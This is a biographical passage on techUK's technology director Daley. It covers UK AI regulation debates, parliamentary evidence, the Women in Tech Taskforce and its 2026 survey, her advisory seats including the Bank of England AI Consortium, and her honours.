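According to Computer Weekly, speakers at techUK's December 2024 summit argued that regulation had to treat AI as a "socio-technical system". On that view, the way an institution uses a tool may cause harm even if the tool passes its tests. This complicates a policy that relies on assurance, although the better kinds of assurance, such as the Kainos workshops, consider how people will use a system.

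Daley and techUK preferred the lighter approach because AI was changing quickly, and Daley thought regulators who knew their sectors could respond with "agility, flexibility and precision". techUK also feared that a new layer of rules would repeat or contradict existing ones. Both are decent arguments against a single AI regulator with a long rulebook. They are weaker against the more modest proposal of a legal duty on existing regulators to take account of the principles, since each regulator could still decide how to do so. Neither argument helps where no suitable regulator exists. On public-sector AI, techUK's best answer was probably its 2021 defence of Article 22, because that was a legal right and applied to government departments too.

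### After the change of government

Labour won the general election in July 2024. In the King's Speech that month, it promised to seek legislation imposing binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. Existing regulators would have continued to oversee most uses of AI. Ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

The white paper's principles stayed in use after the government that wrote them left office. In her November 2024 foreword, Daley described the new government as looking to build on the framework, and in October 2025 techUK was applying the same five principles to immersive environments such as virtual reality.

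Assurance gained most from the change. In June 2026, techUK announced in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* that it would lead the industry advisory group of the AI Assurance Consortium. It said the field had too few qualified people, no agreed statement of what they should be able to do, and no professional body to set standards. Audits are of little use if nobody can tell which auditors are competent. The consortium may well fix that, but its planned code of ethics is voluntary, so the objection about legal force remained in December 2026.

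### Who gives techUK's evidence to Parliament

Daley made many of techUK's public comments on AI, but her colleagues usually gave evidence to parliamentary committees. Antony Walker, the deputy chief executive, was techUK's witness for the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Connected tech* (2022). Neil Ross, of the policy team, gave evidence to the European Scrutiny Committee in July 2023, on the same panel as the Ada Lovelace Institute. He also gave evidence in April 2024 for the European Affairs Committee's *Data adequacy and its implications for UK-EU relations* (2024), although data adequacy had been Daley's main concern about Brexit. Katherine Holden, who headed techUK's work on data analytics and AI, has also given evidence for techUK.

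This looks like an ordinary division of labour, in which Daley ran the technology programmes and sat on government bodies while policy staff handled most select committees. Their work overlapped; for example, Ross and Daley were both contacts for the 2021 response on data protection.

On 28 October 2015, Daley gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's big data inquiry. She told the MPs that 62 per cent of techUK's members expected a significant shortage of big data skills within five years, and that the field could create 56,000 jobs. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, had asked whether the skills gap was a specifically digital problem that the government was failing to address, and said Daley "did not quite answer the second bit". Daley then called for better computing teaching in the long term and easier visas for skilled workers in the meantime, but did not clearly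 say whether the government was doing enough.

She may have appeared on other occasions. UK Parliament's *techUK*, an official list of job titles at the association, includes an unnamed "Associate Director, Tech and Innovation". Daley held that post in 2019 and 2020, but the entry could refer to somebody else. The list omits her title as director, but that does not rule out an appearance, because it also omits the title under which she testified in 2015.

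## The present post and government appointments, 2025–2026

Daley was still director of technology and innovation in mid-November 2026, according to techUK's staff page, *Our Team*. techUK has grown since CSaP wrote its profile and now has more than 100 staff and over 1,100 member companies, more than 600 of them small or fast-growing firms.

Her work covers AI, cloud computing, data, semiconductors, digital identity, digital ethics, quantum and other emerging technologies, and innovation policy, meaning the ways government helps new technology reach the market. A biography that TechTarget published after July 2024 lists data protection and the Internet of Things but not quantum or semiconductors, while techUK's current one lists quantum and semiconductors but not the other two. Antony Walker has overall responsibility for policy at techUK. A separate team handles digital regulation and has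 a policy manager for data and AI, so a new AI law would probably go to Daley's colleagues first.

Member companies help to steer the programmes. A committee of members sets the strategic direction of the AI programme, identifies market opportunities and obstacles, and talks to officials, civil society groups and universities. techUK's published terms of reference require the committee to make sure the programme accurately reflects members' priorities.

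Rory Daniels leads the work on emerging technology with a team of five. They bring companies and officials together, publicise good practice and try to shape government thinking on quantum, semiconductors, robotics and photonics (technology that uses light), among other subjects. Daniels also chairs a committee of 36 senior people from member companies. Five people are unlikely to be expert in all those fields, so they presumably learn much of what they know from members, as Daley did earlier in her career. Tess Buckley's digital ethics programme, which includes the annual summit, focuses on assurance and standards.

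### The Women in Tech Taskforce

Daley's newest government appointment is to the Women in Tech Taskforce. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, held its first meeting on 15 December 2025. The government's announcement, *Launch of Women in Tech taskforce*, put the cost of women leaving tech or changing jobs because of avoidable barriers at £2–3.5 billion a year. Kendall led the group with Anne-Marie Imafidon, the founder of Stemettes, which encourages girls to go into science and technology. Daley was one of the 13 other members, who also included the chief executives of BT and Revolut UK and an official of the Trades Union Congress.

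The terms of reference, *Women in Tech Taskforce* (2026), set a goal of gender parity in the sector. They divide the work into women entering tech, staying in it and leading it, which includes starting companies. Members draft recommendations, persuade companies to act and represent the Taskforce in meetings with ministers. The Taskforce can bring in up to five specialists at a time. It is supposed to develop ways to measure whether government and industry keep their promises, but the terms give it no power to enforce them.

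When techUK (2025) announced the appointment, Daley said that gender equality was "long overdue". techUK listed three points that she would press:

1. Women face barriers at every stage, from getting a first job to raising money for a company, and government and industry should act together at the points where most women drop out.
2. Industry already knows what works, such as programmes for people returning after a break, so government should help to spread these schemes.
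3. Success depends on accountability and access to capital, with measurable commitments, better data and more diversity among the people who decide on investments.

The second point suits techUK's members because companies get credit for the solutions and government's main role is to support them. The third is more demanding, though techUK added that this was "not a compliance issue" but one of competitiveness and growth. techUK did not say what should happen to a company that misses a measurable commitment.

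The Women in Tech Taskforce gathered its first large body of evidence through a public survey, which ran from 11 March to 23 April 2026 and drew 570 responses. The Taskforce's *Building a Future Tech Sector That Works for Everyone* reports that about 95 per cent of respondents were women. About 73 per cent said that changes brought by new technology were already affecting who applies for tech jobs and who succeeds in them. Respondents could choose several stages at which support mattered most, and 80 per cent chose school while 78 per cent chose the return to work after a break.

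Respondents partly supported techUK's claim about knowing what works. They praised bootcamps, apprenticeships, internships and returner programmes. But 107 of the 480 people who described changes in career paths mentioned the early stages, where employers now expect more of newcomers and basic experience is harder to get. Daley's 2019 advice to start teaching new skills does not solve that problem.

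The most common theme was workplace culture. Kendall wrote in the foreword that too many people had described misconduct, harassment and discrimination. techUK's three points mention workplaces only in general terms and omit harassment, which is an awkward subject for an association whose members are the employers. Daley may well have raised the subject in meetings. Access to capital is not among the report's three main themes, but the survey asked mostly about skills and careers, so its absence is a poor measure of how much it matters.

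People chose whether to respond, and the department warned that they did not represent the whole sector. The report says that nearly half of respondents worked in organisations with fewer than ten employees, but only 129 people answered that question. It also says that 74 per cent agreed that improving workplace culture would help women, but the survey question was about how far culture had already helped them. Officials used a government AI tool called Consult to sort the written answers into themes, then checked and revised the results.

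The Taskforce has since lost its original minister and department. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and the government announced that it would abolish the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and divide its work among three departments (UK Parliament, *Machinery of government changes*, 2026). In November the government's *Women in Tech Taskforce* page listed Vicky Foxcroft, a junior minister at the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, as co-chair with Imafidon. Foxcroft's other responsibilities include youth, gambling and loneliness. The Taskforce may have less influence under her than it did under a cabinet minister whose whole job was science and technology.

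Daley was still a member of the Taskforce in November. Emma O'Dwyer of Uber was no longer on the list, and Efua Akumanyi was temporarily covering for Charlene Hunter of Coding Black Females. Vinous Ali and Hayaatun Sillem had changed employers but kept their places, so membership does not seem to depend on staying in the same job. The Taskforce had helped commission a study of the economic gains from removing the barriers, but according to the page, its policy recommendations were still to come.

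The reorganisation also affects the rest of Daley's job, because her programmes now have to deal with three departments. Under the plan in the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and the AI Security Institute move to the Cabinet Office, and digital identity goes to the culture department. A renamed business department takes on science and emerging sectors, which probably include quantum and semiconductors.

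### The four other advisory seats

London Tech Week's biography of Daley for its June 2026 event lists four more seats, all on groups that advise the bodies making the decisions.

The Smart Data Council is the closest to Daley's earlier work, because smart data schemes put into practice the control over personal data that she argued for in 2019. They let customers tell a company to share the data it holds about them with another provider they trust. In open banking, for example, a customer can let a budgeting app see their bank transactions. The government wants at least 20 such schemes by 2035. Its *Smart Data Council* page lists Daley among 21 members, under the minister for the digital economy, but does not give the date she joined.

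Under the council's terms of reference, members are unpaid and have no formal decision-making power. They meet up to four times a year for up to two hours, though they can also work on documents and in sub-committees. They advise on policy, act as a "critical friend" to government, and promote smart data to Parliament, regulators and investors. The National Data Strategy Forum had a similar double role, and it can be hard to give frank private criticism of a policy while also promoting it.

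Daley is a member of the AI Consortium, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the regulator of financial firms, launched on 2 May 2025 to discuss AI in financial services. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) list her at the first meeting. Under the terms of reference, applicants described their experience in up to 500 words and suggested a topic, and staff scored the applications. The Bank of England states that the consortium has "no decision-making capacity" and that neither regulator has to act on its discussions.

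Members divided the detailed work among four workshops, which covered explaining what generative AI does, how AI might spread trouble through the financial system, dependence on a few suppliers, and new uses that existing controls do not fit. The second group distinguished between fast and slow trouble. An outage at a shared AI provider could disrupt many firms within minutes, while similar mistakes by similar models could build up slowly, and people might notice them only by comparing firms. A bank that tests its own system carefully could miss both. The group therefore suggested that regulators ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe, test and contain what AI systems do.

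Daley also attended the June 2026 meeting, where members discussed recent advances in the most capable models. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that some members thought progress had accelerated significantly and feared that it could outpace firms' governance. One member suggested more standardised reporting of AI incidents, so that firms could learn from each other's failures. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people share what was said but not who said it, so none of these views can safely be attributed to Daley.

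Both the council and the consortium ask members to serve in a personal capacity, which is an odd rule for someone whose job is to represent an industry. Members of the Smart Data Council serve as independent experts, do not speak for their organisations, and must keep confidential material private even after they leave. The consortium asks members to reflect "their constituency as a whole" rather than their own employer's interests. That may make sense for someone from a bank, who can speak for banks in general, but Daley's constituency is the technology industry, which her employer, techUK, also represents.

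She is the only person from a trade association in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants*. Most of the others come from financial firms, with a few from universities and technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Her knowledge of suppliers is presumably useful to the consortium. She may also have a conflict of interest when it discusses dependence on a few large suppliers, because some of them may pay membership fees to techUK. The consortium's terms require members to declare such conflicts, and the chairs decide how to handle them.

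Less public information is available about the other two seats. The Satellite Applications Catapult is part of a network of publicly supported centres that help companies turn research into products. According to its *Catapult Advisory Group* page, the group's members advise and challenge the board on strategy and on the yearly programmes funded by its grant. The page lists 12 people, including Daley, but gives no joining dates. techUK does not list satellites among her subjects, but many satellite services depend on data and AI.

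BSI, the UK's national standards body, set up its Digital Strategic Advisory Group in June 2021 to identify where industry most needs standards and good practice, and to contribute to BSI's long-term digital strategy. Daley probably joined later, since BSI (2021) did not name her among the seven founding members and chair. Her membership fits techUK's support for AI assurance, because auditors need agreed standards to check systems against.

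### Public statements on AI policy

On 21 May 2025, Daley gave the opening remarks at the launch of a techUK report, *Evolving Digital Regulation for Growth and Innovation*. The report made ten recommendations, and the day's discussion covered regulators' and industry's shared interest in growth, support for innovation, better information sharing and opportunities in particular sectors. According to techUK's *Pro-Growth Regulation Report Launch* (2025), Daley saw a chance to build on Britain's strengths as a place where regulation supports both innovation and consumer protection, and to help the government achieve economic growth.

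Few people in the room would have disagreed. Speakers on a later panel raised a harder point, that some investors benefit from high barriers to entry while the wider economy gains from competition. The same conflict could arise among techUK's members, since a rule that a large company can easily afford to follow may keep a smaller one out of the market.

techUK summarised Daley's remarks in one sentence, which does not mention AI legislation or the risks of the most advanced models. It therefore does not show whether she still thought, as she had written in 2024, that some AI might need further regulation. Nor does it show what she made of Labour's promised law on the most powerful models. London Tech Week put her on its programme for 9 June 2026, in a session on whether quantum technology would drive the next breakthroughs in AI.

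### Honours and industry lists

Daley was made an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) in the 2025 New Year Honours for services to the technology industry. Computer Weekly, a trade publication, added her to its Most Influential Women in UK Tech Hall of Fame in 2021 and has also longlisted her for UKtech50, its annual list of influential people in the industry. techUK says she has also been a UKtech50 judge. DataIQ included her in its Big Data 100. techUK also says she was named one of the Global Top 100 Data Visionaries for 2020, but does not say who compiled the list.
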